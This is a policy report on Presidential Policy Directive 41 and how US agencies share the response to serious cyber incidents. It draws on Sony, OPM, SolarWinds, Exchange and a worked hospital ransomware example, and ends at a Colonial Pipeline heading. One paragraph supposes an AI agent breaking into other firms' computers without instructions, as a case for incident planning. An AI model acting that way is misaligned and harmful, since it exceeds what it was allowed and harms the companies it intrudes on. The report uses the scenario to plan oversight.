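# Divided federal responsibility for cybersecurity as a precedent for AI risk

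## Why did the US government need to name lead agencies for cyber incidents?

President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) on 26 July 2016 to settle which federal agencies respond to a serious cyber incident and what each does. Under it, three agencies lead at once. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) helps the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) supplies intelligence. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Examples include the theft of a bank's customer files and malware that shuts down a hospital.

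Federal officials had been writing plans for cyber incidents since at least 2004, but they still had not told victims clearly which agency was responsible for what.

### The agencies and the powers they bring

None of the agencies handles a serious incident alone, mainly because each has legal powers the others lack.

The FBI belongs to the Justice Department and investigates federal crimes and foreign espionage inside the United States. Its agents can obtain search warrants, seize servers and arrest people. DHS has the defensive role. Congress created the department's present cyber arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in 2018 to replace the National Protection and Programs Directorate. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect their systems. It has little such power over private companies and mostly offers them technical help, which they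 can refuse.

ODNI oversees and coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Congress created it by law in 2004, and its director works through powers over the agencies' budgets, what they collect and how they share it. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, which is sometimes the only way to learn who is behind an attack. The law sharply restricts its surveillance inside the country. Some departments each look after one sector of the economy, such as Energy for the power grid and the Treasury for banks. (PPD-41 calls them sector-specific agencies; officials now say sector risk management agencies.) Their legal powers vary widely. The Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders to grid operators once the president declares a grid emergency, while other departments have little more than contacts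 and knowledge of the industry.

### Leading without commanding

Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025), in *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?*, describe a lead agency as the organisation that manages the actions of several agencies after a critical event, such as a hurricane or the derailment of a train carrying chemicals. The role goes to whichever agency is best qualified for the event. The Federal Emergency Management Agency leads after most disasters, and the FBI leads in federal criminal investigations. Ihme and colleagues also write that cyber incident response had no lead agency until 2023. Obama had named three in 2016, in PPD-41, so the claim can be true only if it refers to an agency in charge of the whole response. Much of the later argument about PPD-41 is about whether naming a lead for each part of the response is enough to provide a lead for the whole.

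A lead agency coordinates other agencies but cannot give them orders. The distinction is clearest in an older order, President George W. Bush's *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (2008), which had DHS set up a cybersecurity centre and gave its director "coordination authority" over the heads of the participating cyber organisations. The director could require them to consult one another but could not give them orders or compel them to agree. PPD-41 follows the same idea, so every agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. The FBI can bring DHS into discussions about a hacked company, but it cannot order DHS engineers to leave an infected server untouched while agents collect evidence.

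Both orders are presidential directives, which are instructions from the president to the executive branch. A directive can arrange the powers that agencies already have but cannot add to them, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress. Congress can go further by passing a statute, which can create an agency, fund it, or put duties on private companies. Under Bush's directive, NSPD-54, agencies had to act within existing law and the money Congress provided, and nobody could go to court to enforce it. Obama's directive likewise left the agencies' legal authorities unchanged. Neither directive therefore gave a company under attack a legal right to anyone's help.

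### Plans without a lead, 2004 to 2016

The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Incident Annex* (2004), a supplement to the national plan for all emergencies, describes a National Cyber Response Coordination Group made up of senior officials from the agencies that prevent cyber attacks, investigate them or repair the damage. The group provided expertise to a more general crisis committee under the department.

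Bush kept the group in NSPD-54. It was to convene after a cyber incident, coordinate the agencies' work and help them share information. He also assigned standing responsibilities. DHS was to lead the protection of most civilian federal systems, and the Defense Department was to defend its own. The Director of National Intelligence was to analyse intelligence on cyber threats. The FBI was to run a joint task force for investigations, again without directing the operations of the other agencies in it. The three roles of 2016 are recognisable in these assignments. But Bush named no agency to lead the response when a particular company was attacked. The White House had also classified the directive Top Secret, so the company could not have looked up the arrangement.

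DHS then began work on the public National Cyber Incident Response Plan and finished a draft in late 2009. According to Nextgov's *DHS completes draft of plan on how to respond* (2009), the draft defined roles for each sector, and sectors could add their own playbooks. A new 24-hour watch centre, staffed by DHS, the Justice Department, the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, would have a key part in any response. An interim version, DHS's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2010), followed in September 2010. Its appendices covered the responsibilities of every federal department, the states and private infrastructure owners.

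GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 16 of the 22 recommendations in a 2009 White House review of cyber policy had no milestones or plans for carrying them out. It asked the White House's cybersecurity coordinator to designate roles and responsibilities. In *What happens if we experience a cyber event with national impact?*, Dix (2015) considered whether DHS, the FBI, the Defense Department or the National Security Council would be in charge. Dix could not name one because the incident response plan was still a draft at the White House, more than four years after its interim version.

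Congress had meanwhile required a plan by law in 2014, but this did little to speed up the work. Behr (2016), in *White House moves to finish national cyberattack recovery plan*, attributed the delay to "turf issues" among some of the agencies. DHS released the final version only in January 2017, after Obama had ordered its completion (Defense Daily, *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*). It included lessons from exercises and real incidents, but CISA (2023) notes that it also kept key concepts and principles from 2010. This fits Behr's explanation, because officials had many of the main ideas for six years and seem to have lacked agreement, or somebody able to impose it.

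### Sony Pictures and the Office of Personnel Management

On 24 November 2014, employees of the film studio Sony Pictures logged on to find a red skeleton on their screens and a threat to publish the company's data. Malware wiped nearly half of the studio's 6,800 personal computers and more than half of its 1,555 servers, according to *The Hacking of Sony Pictures* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Over the following weeks the attackers released films, executives' emails and 47,000 Social Security numbers. Losses may have topped $150 million, by the same account. The attack appears to have been a response to *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, and on 16 December the attackers threatened violence against audiences who went to see it.

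By then several federal agencies were involved, but they were not coordinated. Nusca (2015), in *Sony, FBI weren’t on same page during Sony Pictures hack*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the FBI withheld information from Sony and did not advise it on how to respond. The cinema owners' association asked DHS for information and received very little. Federal officials told the owners that there was no threat to cinemas, while admitting that they did not know whether this was true. DeSimone and Horton (2017), in *Sony’s Nightmare Before Christmas*, add that the five largest North American cinema chains dropped the film within a day, although DHS had quickly called the threat unfounded. Sony cancelled the Christmas release, then partly reversed its decision after President Obama criticised it in public.

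The account of the FBI's conduct rests on one newspaper's reporting, and the FBI may have had decent reasons for some of what it did. DeSimone and Horton point out that it may want to keep technical findings private to build a case for prosecution. The White House also had a forum where agencies could pool what they knew. Lisa Monaco, Obama's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, had set up an interagency Cyber Response Group earlier that year, and an official told Insurance Journal (2014) that its members had discussed the Sony attack. But these Situation Room meetings evidently didn't give Sony anyone to talk to.

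The government also had problems with cyber intelligence. The NSA had been inside North Korean networks since about 2010, PRI (2015) reported, yet did not identify the attack on Sony until too late. In February 2015 Monaco called the attack "a game changer" and said that no single government body was responsible for producing coordinated assessments of cyber threats, according to The Star (2015). She announced that the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC) would be created within ODNI to do this. The center covered intelligence support, one of the three roles later assigned to lead agencies, but the FBI and DHS still had to sort out the other two.

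The first known intrusion into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel files, dates from July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). The computer emergency team at DHS alerted OPM to a data theft on 20 March 2014, according to Krebs on Security's (2016) account of the committee's findings. OPM then watched the intruder for some months with the FBI and the NSA to learn more about the operation. During that time, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held background investigation files.

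OPM eventually expelled this intruder, but a second one had entered weeks earlier with a contractor's credentials. CBS News reported that nobody noticed the second intruder until April 2015. The worst losses happened in the meantime. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) lists the theft of background check records in July and August 2014, 4.2 million personnel records that December and 5.6 million fingerprints in March 2015.

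Here the agencies did talk to each other. The House committee mainly blamed OPM's leaders for failing to grasp how far the compromise went, and a named lead agency probably would not have fixed that. The case is better evidence of a conflict between two sensible aims. Investigators want to leave an intruder alone so that they can learn from it, while the network's owner wants the intruder removed. Electric utilities also complained about this conflict. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, their trade association, told Behr that the FBI's natural inclination was to "put yellow tape around everything", while a utility needs the details of an attack immediately so that it can search its own systems. If nobody is explicitly responsible for arguing for repair, investigation can easily take priority by default.

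### Whom to call

Monaco (2016), in *Remarks by APHSCT Lisa O. Monaco at the International Conference*, presented PPD-41 on the day of its release. She mentioned Sony and OPM, and said the directive would help answer a question she had heard too often from companies and citizens: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said people often asked him the same thing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) also cited private-sector requests for clarity about federal roles, as well as experience from counterterrorism and disaster response.

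Officials who had to work with the directive described it more modestly, agreeing on a panel covered in FCW's *Why PPD-41 is evolutionary, not revolutionary* (2016) that it codified practices developed during recent attacks. Richard Schaeffer, a former NSA official, thought the quarrel over "who's in charge?" was already in the recent past, but he doubted that a small business could tell from PPD-41 whom to call, when, and what to expect afterwards. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 41* thought the directive did not sufficiently answer who is in charge and gave companies no clear focal point.

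The critics were largely right about the second complaint. A victim who wanted one telephone number now had at least two, one for the people hunting the attacker and one for the people helping with repairs. No directive could have resolved the first complaint. If Obama had put a single agency in charge of everything, it would still have lacked the other agencies' legal powers, which only Congress could grant.

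A serious incident with the most capable AI systems would raise the same problem. Suppose that thieves copy a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or that an AI agent breaks into other firms' computers without instructions from anyone. Within the same few days, investigators would have to establish who or what did it, technical responders would have to help contain the damage and warn others at risk, and intelligence agencies would have to find out whether a foreign government was involved. The developer would need to know whom to call, as Sony did. In the second case, the developer asking for help might also be under investigation, unlike Sony in 2014.

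## How does the 2016 directive divide the work?

PPD-41's principles and division of tasks apply to every cyber incident, whether the victim is a company or a government office. Its provisions for the three lead agencies and the committees above them apply only to "significant" incidents. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) covers the committees, the government's own networks and the preparations each agency had to make. The Department of Homeland Security added detail in its December 2016 response plan, and CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, revised that plan.

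### Definitions and principles

The White House definition of a cyber incident covers hacking and threats to physical equipment that computers control, and it may include a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet. It does not require an attacker, so a faulty software update that stopped an airline's check-in system would seem to qualify.

A significant cyber incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to the country's security, economy or relations with other states, or to Americans' health, safety, civil liberties or public confidence. Officials can therefore act before the harm has happened. They can also consider related incidents together, so thefts of records from two thousand dental practices through the same billing software might be significant, even though a theft from one practice is a local crime.

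Five principles guide the response to any incident. The principle of shared responsibility is mostly a general statement that individuals, companies and agencies all have an interest in protecting the country and complementary parts to play. Under "risk-based response", agencies base their effort on the risk to the victim and to the country. Under the more practical principle of "respecting affected entities", federal responders must protect the details of the incident and sensitive business information as far as the law allows, and they generally leave it to the victim to notify the public and other affected companies. If the government has a strong reason to make its own statement, it coordinates with the victim as far as possible.

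Under the principle of "unity of governmental effort", whichever agency first learns of an incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. This rule would have helped Sony, because a victim who calls the wrong agency still reaches the right one. The last principle, "enabling restoration and recovery", deals with the conflict between investigators and repairers. Responders are to help the victim recover while balancing investigative and national security needs, public health and safety, and a return to normal operations as quickly as possible. The directive does not rank these aims, so people must settle the conflict in each case.

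### The tasks in each line of effort

PPD-41 calls its strands of work "concurrent lines of effort". Concurrent means that the repair team does not wait for the investigators to finish.

Threat response deals with the attacker. Investigators work at the victim's site, collect evidence and intelligence, determine who was responsible, link the attack to related incidents and identify other victims. They also look for ways to pursue or disrupt the attacker and to reduce the immediate threat, such as by seizing a server. The Justice Department leads this work through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, a centre at the FBI with staff from more than 20 agencies. The White House justified the choice by saying that significant incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor".

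In asset response, technical staff help the victim protect its systems, fix the weaknesses and limit the harm. They also work out who else has the same weakness and whether the failure could spread through an industry or a region, and they advise on how to use federal help to speed recovery. DHS leads this work through its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, a watch centre that later became part of CISA.

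Some tasks belong to both groups. Both may talk to the victim to understand what happened, explain what federal help is available, pass on what they learn and share information with other agencies. This overlap is hard to avoid because investigators and engineers need many of the same facts, but the victim may have to explain the incident twice.

Intelligence support serves both groups. ODNI, through CTIIC, builds a picture of the threat, shares intelligence, analyses trends, identifies gaps in what is known and supports efforts to weaken the attacker's capabilities. The Department of Homeland Security's plan adds that CTIIC coordinates any new intelligence collection and can seek declassification or "tear-line" reports, which give the same information at different levels of classification. Without these, a company whose staff have no security clearances might never learn what the government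 knows about its attacker.

The directive treats the affected entity's own response as a separate line of work. When the victim is a federal agency, that agency is responsible for keeping its operations running, absorbing the financial losses, protecting privacy, managing legal liability, meeting notification duties, and dealing with employees, the press and Congress. When the victim is a company, the government typically takes no part in this work but stays informed. The sector agency, such as the Department of Energy for a power company, leads the federal effort to understand how the incident could affect the industry's operations. In its fact sheet, the White House conceded that, for the victim, the activities in the affected entity's line "may well be the most important".

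### Three levels of coordination

The Cyber Response Group, the White House forum that Lisa Monaco had set up before the Sony attack, sits at the top. PPD-41 formalized it and abolished the National Cyber Response Coordination Group of 2004. Its members are senior officials from State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy, DHS, the Secret Service, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ODNI, the FBI and its joint task force, the CIA and the NSA. Other departments, such as Health and Human Services, attend by invitation. Under the White House's annex, the president's cybersecurity coordinator chairs the group. DHS's plan, written within five months of the directive, instead names the holder of Monaco's post as chair.

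The group makes policy on significant incidents. It receives regular updates, settles disputes that lower bodies cannot, considers response options and coordinates what the government tells the public. When it needs a higher-level decision, it makes a recommendation to the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials. The Principals Committee, made up of the department heads, ranks above the Deputies Committee, and the president ranks above both.

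The Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG) handles operations and exists only for one incident. Officials can form it in several ways:

- The Principals Committee, the Deputies Committee or the Cyber Response Group directs its formation.
- Two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group request it. The relevant sector agencies count for this purpose.
- A significant incident affects an infrastructure operator that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as one where a cyber incident could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects. In this case, formation is compulsory and no agency has to ask.

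The documents differ on whether every significant incident gets a Cyber UCG. According to the White House fact sheet, the lead agencies "will form" one for a significant incident. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that the government "may form" one. The department's wording fits the directive better, since the directive's list of triggers would serve little purpose if every significant incident got a Cyber UCG.

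The Cyber UCG normally includes the three lead agencies and the sector agencies for any industry affected. States, foreign governments and companies can join when the facts of the incident require it. Members share information, agree on priorities for response and recovery, bring in missing agencies and keep public statements consistent. If the incident also has physical effects, such as a power cut, the Cyber UCG combines with the group managing those effects. Each lead agency coordinates its own line of work, keeps it aligned with the others and recommends to the Cyber Response Group any extra resources needed. The directive and annex name a chair for the Cyber Response Group but not for the Cyber UCG, which is the clearest sign in the text that PPD-41 assigns no overall lead.

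Company membership is voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security wanted representatives who could commit their organisation's people and resources to a shared plan. Under the 2024 draft, outsiders join a Cyber UCG only in limited circumstances, and CISA instead gathers companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing partnership with industry. In a press release about the draft, CISA advertised "a defined path for non-federal stakeholders" to take part in coordination, which mostly means taking part outside the Cyber UCG.

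A Cyber UCG dissolves when the agencies no longer need their emergency coordination procedures, or when one agency can manage what remains by itself.

The lowest level is in the field, where local staff from the lead agencies for threat and asset response must coordinate with each other and with the victim, and may work from the victim's premises. An affected company will mostly deal with these staff.

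### The severity scale

Officials rate an incident's significance from 0 to 5, on a scale the White House released with PPD-41. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from US-CERT, the computer emergency team at DHS, give each level a colour and a description.

| Level | Label | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
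| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | May have an impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely to have such an impact |
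| 0 | Baseline (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

An incident is significant at level 3 or above, where a demonstrable effect is "likely" rather than one that "may" happen, as at level 2. Under the 2016 plan, the three centres that act for the lead agencies assess the incident jointly, and DHS may ask the affected industry for its view. CISA's 2024 draft gives the decision to the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. The draft also applies from level 2, so agencies can begin coordinating before they are sure an incident is significant.

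If an incident on a federal agency's own systems meets the legal threshold for a "major incident", it automatically counts as significant under PPD-41. The affected agency decides whether its incident is major, although US-CERT will suggest that label if its own analysis rates the incident orange or higher.

The scale's colours got most of the attention at first. They looked like the much-mocked terrorism alert system of the 2000s, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complained the next day that Twitter chatter about them was distracting from a useful directive. The scale is a tool for agencies, and the public doesn't have to do anything when the level changes.

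A more serious complaint is that two sensible people can use the scale and get different answers. Harry and Gallagher (2017), in *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, applied it to the Sony attack. An official who saw only damage to one company's finances and reputation could choose level 1, while another who saw the threats to cinemas as an assault on free speech could choose level 3. At level 1 Sony would have received routine help, and at level 3 the White House would have coordinated the response. If the United States had retaliated with military force and North Korea had responded, the attack could have reached level 4. Harry and Gallagher also object that the scale ties severity to the type of action. Destroyed hardware ranks high, even though it matters little if the victim has spares or is a youth soccer league.

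DHS analysts calculated scores based on the effect on services and information, the difficulty of recovery, where in the network the activity took place, the type of attacker and how much other sectors depended on the victim. Each score was a weighted average between 0 and 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, and the analysts then converted it to a colour. The arithmetic is consistent, but people have to choose the inputs.

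Harry and Gallagher propose an index based on how much of an organisation an attack disrupts, how badly and for how long. It would make comparisons between victims fairer, but it measures only harm to the organisation and leaves out the wider effects on the economy and the public, which are the focus of levels 3 to 5. It also depends on the duration of the disruption, which responders can only guess on the first day. Some judgment seems unavoidable. CISA's 2024 draft describes the scale as a qualitative baseline for discussion and lists a national scoring process among the work still to do.

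Most incidents probably fall well below the level that calls for the directive's full response. Harry and Gallagher collected 2,030 cyber events from news reports between January 2014 and August 2016. Of the 668 that disrupted an organisation's operations, 96% were defaced websites, hijacked accounts or floods of outside traffic that blocked access to a site. Only 26 affected internal communications, data or equipment. Harry and Gallagher acknowledge that their sample is not representative.

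### Limits written into the text

The White House said that a Cyber UCG does not alter agencies' authorities or their "leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". The group can agree that the FBI should send forensic specialists to Ohio, but only the FBI can send them.

Military and intelligence networks are exceptions. The Secretary of Defense manages both the threat response and the asset response on the Defense Department's network, and the Director of National Intelligence manages both on the intelligence agencies' systems. Other agencies help as appropriate. PPD-41 separates the two roles everywhere else, so these exceptions show that the White House did not regard separation as essential. Combining the roles is easier where the government owns the network and the official already has authority over the people who run it.

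Civilian agencies also keep control of their own systems. If an incident affects only one agency's operations, that agency decides when to restart a system. If it affects several agencies or services to the public, the agency that owns the system still decides, but the White House budget office and the lead agencies for threat and asset response must first give it a single written recommendation. The annex does not require the two lead agencies to put a joint view in writing anywhere else, and this requirement does not apply when the victim is private.

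PPD-41 also leaves out retaliation. Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post, quoted in CircleID's *United States Issues Cyber Incident Coordination Policy* (2016), noted that the directive does not discuss whether to impose sanctions, pursue indictments or publicly blame another country. The Cyber Response Group can consider such options but has no guidance on choosing among them.

### Preparation and the national plan

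In the annex, the White House set deadlines for agencies to prepare. Each regular participant in the Cyber Response Group had 90 days to write "enhanced coordination procedures", which are plans for handling an incident too large for the agency's normal staff. They cover dedicated leaders, extra personnel, rooms, communications and contacts at other agencies. Each agency also had to name a trained senior executive to oversee its part in a Cyber UCG, and a sector agency had to name one for every sector it was responsible for. DHS had ten sectors, including chemicals, dams and information technology.

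Sector agencies had 120 days to match their plans with those of infrastructure operators. All agencies had 150 days to update their training and 180 days to include the directive in their exercises. They also had to keep a pool of staff trained in the national system for managing disasters. After each Cyber UCG dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must order a review of the UCG's work, with a report due within 30 days. Agencies must change their plans where the report shows a need. The annex sets no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

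The 180-day deadline also applied to a national response plan and a "concept of operations" explaining how a Cyber UCG would work. The Department of Homeland Security produced the plan, which repeats the structure of PPD-41, describes 14 capabilities that responders need, from forensics to public warning, and lists contacts for victims. The department called the plan a strategic framework and said it was not a tactical or operational plan.

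CISA tried to make the 2024 version easier to use by dividing the work into detection and response, with tables showing who makes each decision and on what information. For example, CISA chooses which companies to bring in, after consulting the other leads, while the Cyber UCG sets priorities for the response. CISA also offered to act as the group's secretariat, which would call meetings and keep records. Disputes that the group cannot settle still go to the Cyber Response Group. The follow-on tasks at the back of the draft include a concept of operations for the Cyber UCG, covering how to set one up, who takes part and what they do. Obama had asked for that document in 2016, and CISA thought the lead agencies still had to write a usable one.

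### A hospital chain, hour by hour

To see how the parts work together, suppose ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand money for the key, hits a private chain of 40 hospitals in five states at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

Nurses lose access to patient records and emergency departments start turning ambulances away. At this stage the hospital chain does all the work itself. Its managers switch to paper charts, call their lawyers and decide whether to disconnect the hospitals whose systems still work. They also have to decide whether to pay, and PPD-41 has no clause on payment.

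At 4 a.m. the chain's security chief phones the local FBI office. The contact list in DHS's plan also includes its own watch centre, the Secret Service and the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The chief could also have called the sector agency, which for hospitals is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Which agency the chief calls should not matter much, because the FBI must now notify the others. Its duty officer alerts CISA, HHS and ODNI.

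By 7 a.m. FBI agents are at the chain's data centre. CISA's engineers arrive later, since the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) generally gives on-site technical help only if the victim asks or consents. A security firm working for the chain is already copying disks, and the agents want copies too. DHS expected parallel forensic work and defended it in the plan on the grounds that each team may have access to different data.

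The first conflict over evidence comes at 9 a.m. The chain has clean backups and wants to wipe and rebuild the servers at its largest hospital. An FBI agent asks it to wait. Wiping a server destroys the malware on it, and even restarting it erases its memory, which may hold traces of the encryption key. Under PPD-41, the agent must consider patients' safety and the need for a quick recovery as well as the investigation. But the chain decides, because it owns the servers and the directive gave the FBI no new power over them. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize a particular machine. Otherwise its agents can only try to persuade the chain, and CISA's engineers are there to argue for repair. The two sides would probably agree to copy the memory and disks of a few servers and rebuild the rest at once.

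At noon, NSA analysts recognise the malware from an earlier operation by a foreign intelligence service. CTIIC combines this with the FBI's findings and asks for an unclassified version to give to the chain. Meanwhile, CISA discovers that 60 other hospitals use the same vulnerable remote-access software. It must identify others at risk, but it must also protect the chain's details and generally defer to the chain on notifying other victims. CISA can meet both duties by consulting the chain and issuing a technical warning that doesn't name it.

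The three federal centres compare their assessments at 2 p.m. Diverted ambulances are a demonstrable effect on public health, so the incident is at least level 3. The FBI argues for level 4 because a foreign state is suspected. They don't have to settle this yet, since the incident is significant at either level. The chain is not one of the operators that require a Cyber UCG, so Justice and DHS request one at 4 p.m.

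The group meets at 6 p.m. with the FBI, CISA, CTIIC and HHS. The chain accepts an invitation and sends its chief operating officer, who can commit staff and money. They agree to restore emergency departments and intensive care first, and to issue one public statement. HHS also works with the five states on where to send patients. The 2024 draft places that work outside the cyber plan and generally assigns it to a separate group for physical consequences.

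On Sunday morning a harder conflict arises. FBI agents have gained access to one of the attackers' servers and found the decryption keys. With the keys, the hospitals, which are still working on paper, could recover most of their records within a day. But using them would reveal the FBI's access, and the agents want two more days to identify the attackers and find other victims. CISA's 2024 draft lists decryption, if available, among the help the FBI can provide, but sets no deadline. The chain cannot decide this time, because the FBI controls its own operation. CISA and HHS can object in the Cyber UCG, but they cannot outvote the FBI. If the FBI refuses to release the keys, they can take the matter to the Cyber Response Group and then, if necessary, to the two committees and the president, who can order the FBI to release them.

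Under PPD-41, whoever controls the thing in dispute decides what to do with it. The chain makes decisions about its servers, and the FBI makes decisions about its own operation. If the malware had struck a Veterans Affairs hospital, that department would have decided when to restart its systems, possibly after a written recommendation from the budget office, the FBI and CISA. If the hospital had been on the Defense Department's network, the Secretary of Defense would have been responsible for both the investigation and the repairs.

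By Monday the FBI is confident about which state was responsible. The Cyber Response Group works out what to say in public and coordinates the statement with the chain as far as possible. The National Security Council considers whether to impose sanctions.

Eleven days later the hospitals are running normally and CISA's engineers have gone home. Only the criminal investigation remains, and the FBI can handle it alone, so the Cyber UCG dissolves. The chair of the Cyber Response Group orders the review and receives the report within 30 days. The annex does not require anyone to publish the report or show it to the hospitals.

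## How did the division hold up in real incidents?

Obama signed PPD-41 in July 2016, but the first publicly known Cyber UCG dates from December 2020. The Congressional Research Service, in *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), counted four by January 2025. Three were for intrusions by foreign spies, and one was for preparations connected with Russia's war in Ukraine. There may have been more, since nobody has to announce a Cyber UCG or report it to Congress.

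Five incidents between 2020 and 2024 put the division under real strain.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who led the federal response | Cyber UCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | FireEye, a security company | FBI, CISA and ODNI, with NSA support | Yes |
| Microsoft Exchange, March 2021 | Outside researchers, who told Microsoft | FBI, CISA and ODNI, with NSA support | Yes, with companies taking part |
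| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A Colonial employee | Energy Department overall, FBI for the investigation | Unclear |
| Kaseya, July 2021 | Kaseya and its customers | FBI for the investigation, CISA for advice to victims | None publicly known |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 onward | CISA on federal networks, Microsoft at some telephone companies | FBI, CISA and ODNI | Yes |

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), and later used Orion to enter the networks of its customers, including nine federal agencies. The agencies had installed the hackers' back door as part of an ordinary update from a supplier they trusted.

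No federal agency noticed the SolarWinds intrusion for almost two years. FireEye found the back door in SolarWinds' Orion software while investigating a theft from its own network, and disclosed it on 13 December 2020. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion the same day. By 16 December, TechTarget reported, the three lead agencies (the FBI, CISA and ODNI) had announced a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Their joint statement, published by CISA, cited PPD-41 and said the group would unify their efforts while each agency kept to its "separate responsibilities".

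A second statement, which CISA published on 5 January 2021, added the NSA in a supporting role and described the attacker as "likely Russian in origin". PPD-41 gives the NSA no line of effort of its own, but ODNI doesn't intercept communications, so it needed the NSA for a case of foreign espionage. The directive was flexible enough that the NSA could join without a dispute over who was leading.

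The working group was formed quickly, three days after disclosure, and nobody seems to have quarrelled in public over roles. The clean-up was much slower, and CISA and some of the affected agencies were still working on it when GAO published its review in January 2022. In the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022), Representative Carolyn Maloney called this troubling and saw "significant gaps" in the government's ability to respond. The agencies could answer that they had taken the urgent steps early. Removing a skilled intruder who has had months to hide is slow under any arrangement, and most of that work fell to the agencies that owned the networks, as PPD-41 intended.

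### Microsoft Exchange

The second Cyber UCG began while the first was still running. Microsoft announced in March 2021 that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange Server, the email software that many organisations run on their own machines. Outside researchers had reported some of the flaws to the company in January. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

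Installing Microsoft's patch fixed the vulnerability but did not remove attackers who had already broken in. They had left behind web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server through an ordinary web connection. A dentist's office could therefore install the patch, assume the problem was solved and still have an intruder in its email.

The Cyber UCG had the same members as the SolarWinds group, again with NSA support, but it also brought in several companies. Agency officials told GAO that these companies took part in a "more robust manner" than in earlier groups. This mattered because Microsoft knew the software and could reach its users far better than any agency could. The White House credited the companies' involvement with speeding up a Microsoft tool that let small organisations patch and clean a server with one click. Packet Storm reported that the White House planned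 to use lessons from both groups in later incidents.

Many owners still didn't act. In April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove web shells from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States without first asking the owners. Agents copied each web shell as evidence and sent it a command to delete itself. They did not install Microsoft's patch or search for other malware, so a server could still be vulnerable to other attackers. The Justice Department defended the operation by saying that the owners had left the web shells in place despite weeks of public warnings, that a judge had approved the removal, and that the command deleted nothing else. The FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards.

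Under PPD-41, removing malware from a victim's server looks like asset response, which is CISA's job. But CISA can enter a private server only with the owner's consent, while the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant. The FBI therefore did the repair work. This was a sensible improvisation, but it shows that the tasks the directive assigns to agencies do not match their legal powers, and that a lead agency may have to rely on another agency's powers to finish its own job.

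### GAO's review of the two responses

GAO's report on SolarWinds and Exchange (GAO-22-104746) is the most systematic public review of how Cyber UCGs work. Its auditors read the response plans, press releases, joint statements and guidance from the FBI, CISA, ODNI and the NSA. They analysed incident reports from the affected agencies and the reviews that agencies wrote afterwards, and interviewed officials.

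The officials named two things that had helped. Coordinating with companies made the agencies' work more efficient, and having one central forum improved coordination both among agencies and with the companies. They also named two that had hurt:

- Agencies often found it slow, difficult and time-consuming to share information with each other.
- Agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence that investigators could collect.

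A log records who connected to a system and when. If one department keeps its logs for a year and another deletes them after a month, investigators can follow an intruder through the first department and lose the trail in the second. GAO thought that an executive order President Joe Biden signed in May 2021 could help with both problems if agencies carried it out properly. The order covered information from contractors and the keeping of logs, among other things. Legal limits on what agencies could share also slowed the response, according to SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. A Cyber UCG cannot remove these limits because it leaves every agency's legal authorities unchanged.

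GAO's findings deserve some caution because the lessons came from the agencies it was examining, and agencies are unlikely to suggest giving their own role to somebody else. GAO described what the agencies did and learned, but it did not try to establish whether another arrangement would have been faster, and it probably could not have done so with only two cases. Both cases involved foreign spies and the government's own networks, so the review has little bearing on criminal attacks against a private company that has not asked for help, as happened four months after SolarWinds left the headlines.

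GAO made no new recommendations in the report, but it noted that agencies had not fully carried out about 900 of the roughly 3,700 cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010.

### Colonial Pipeline

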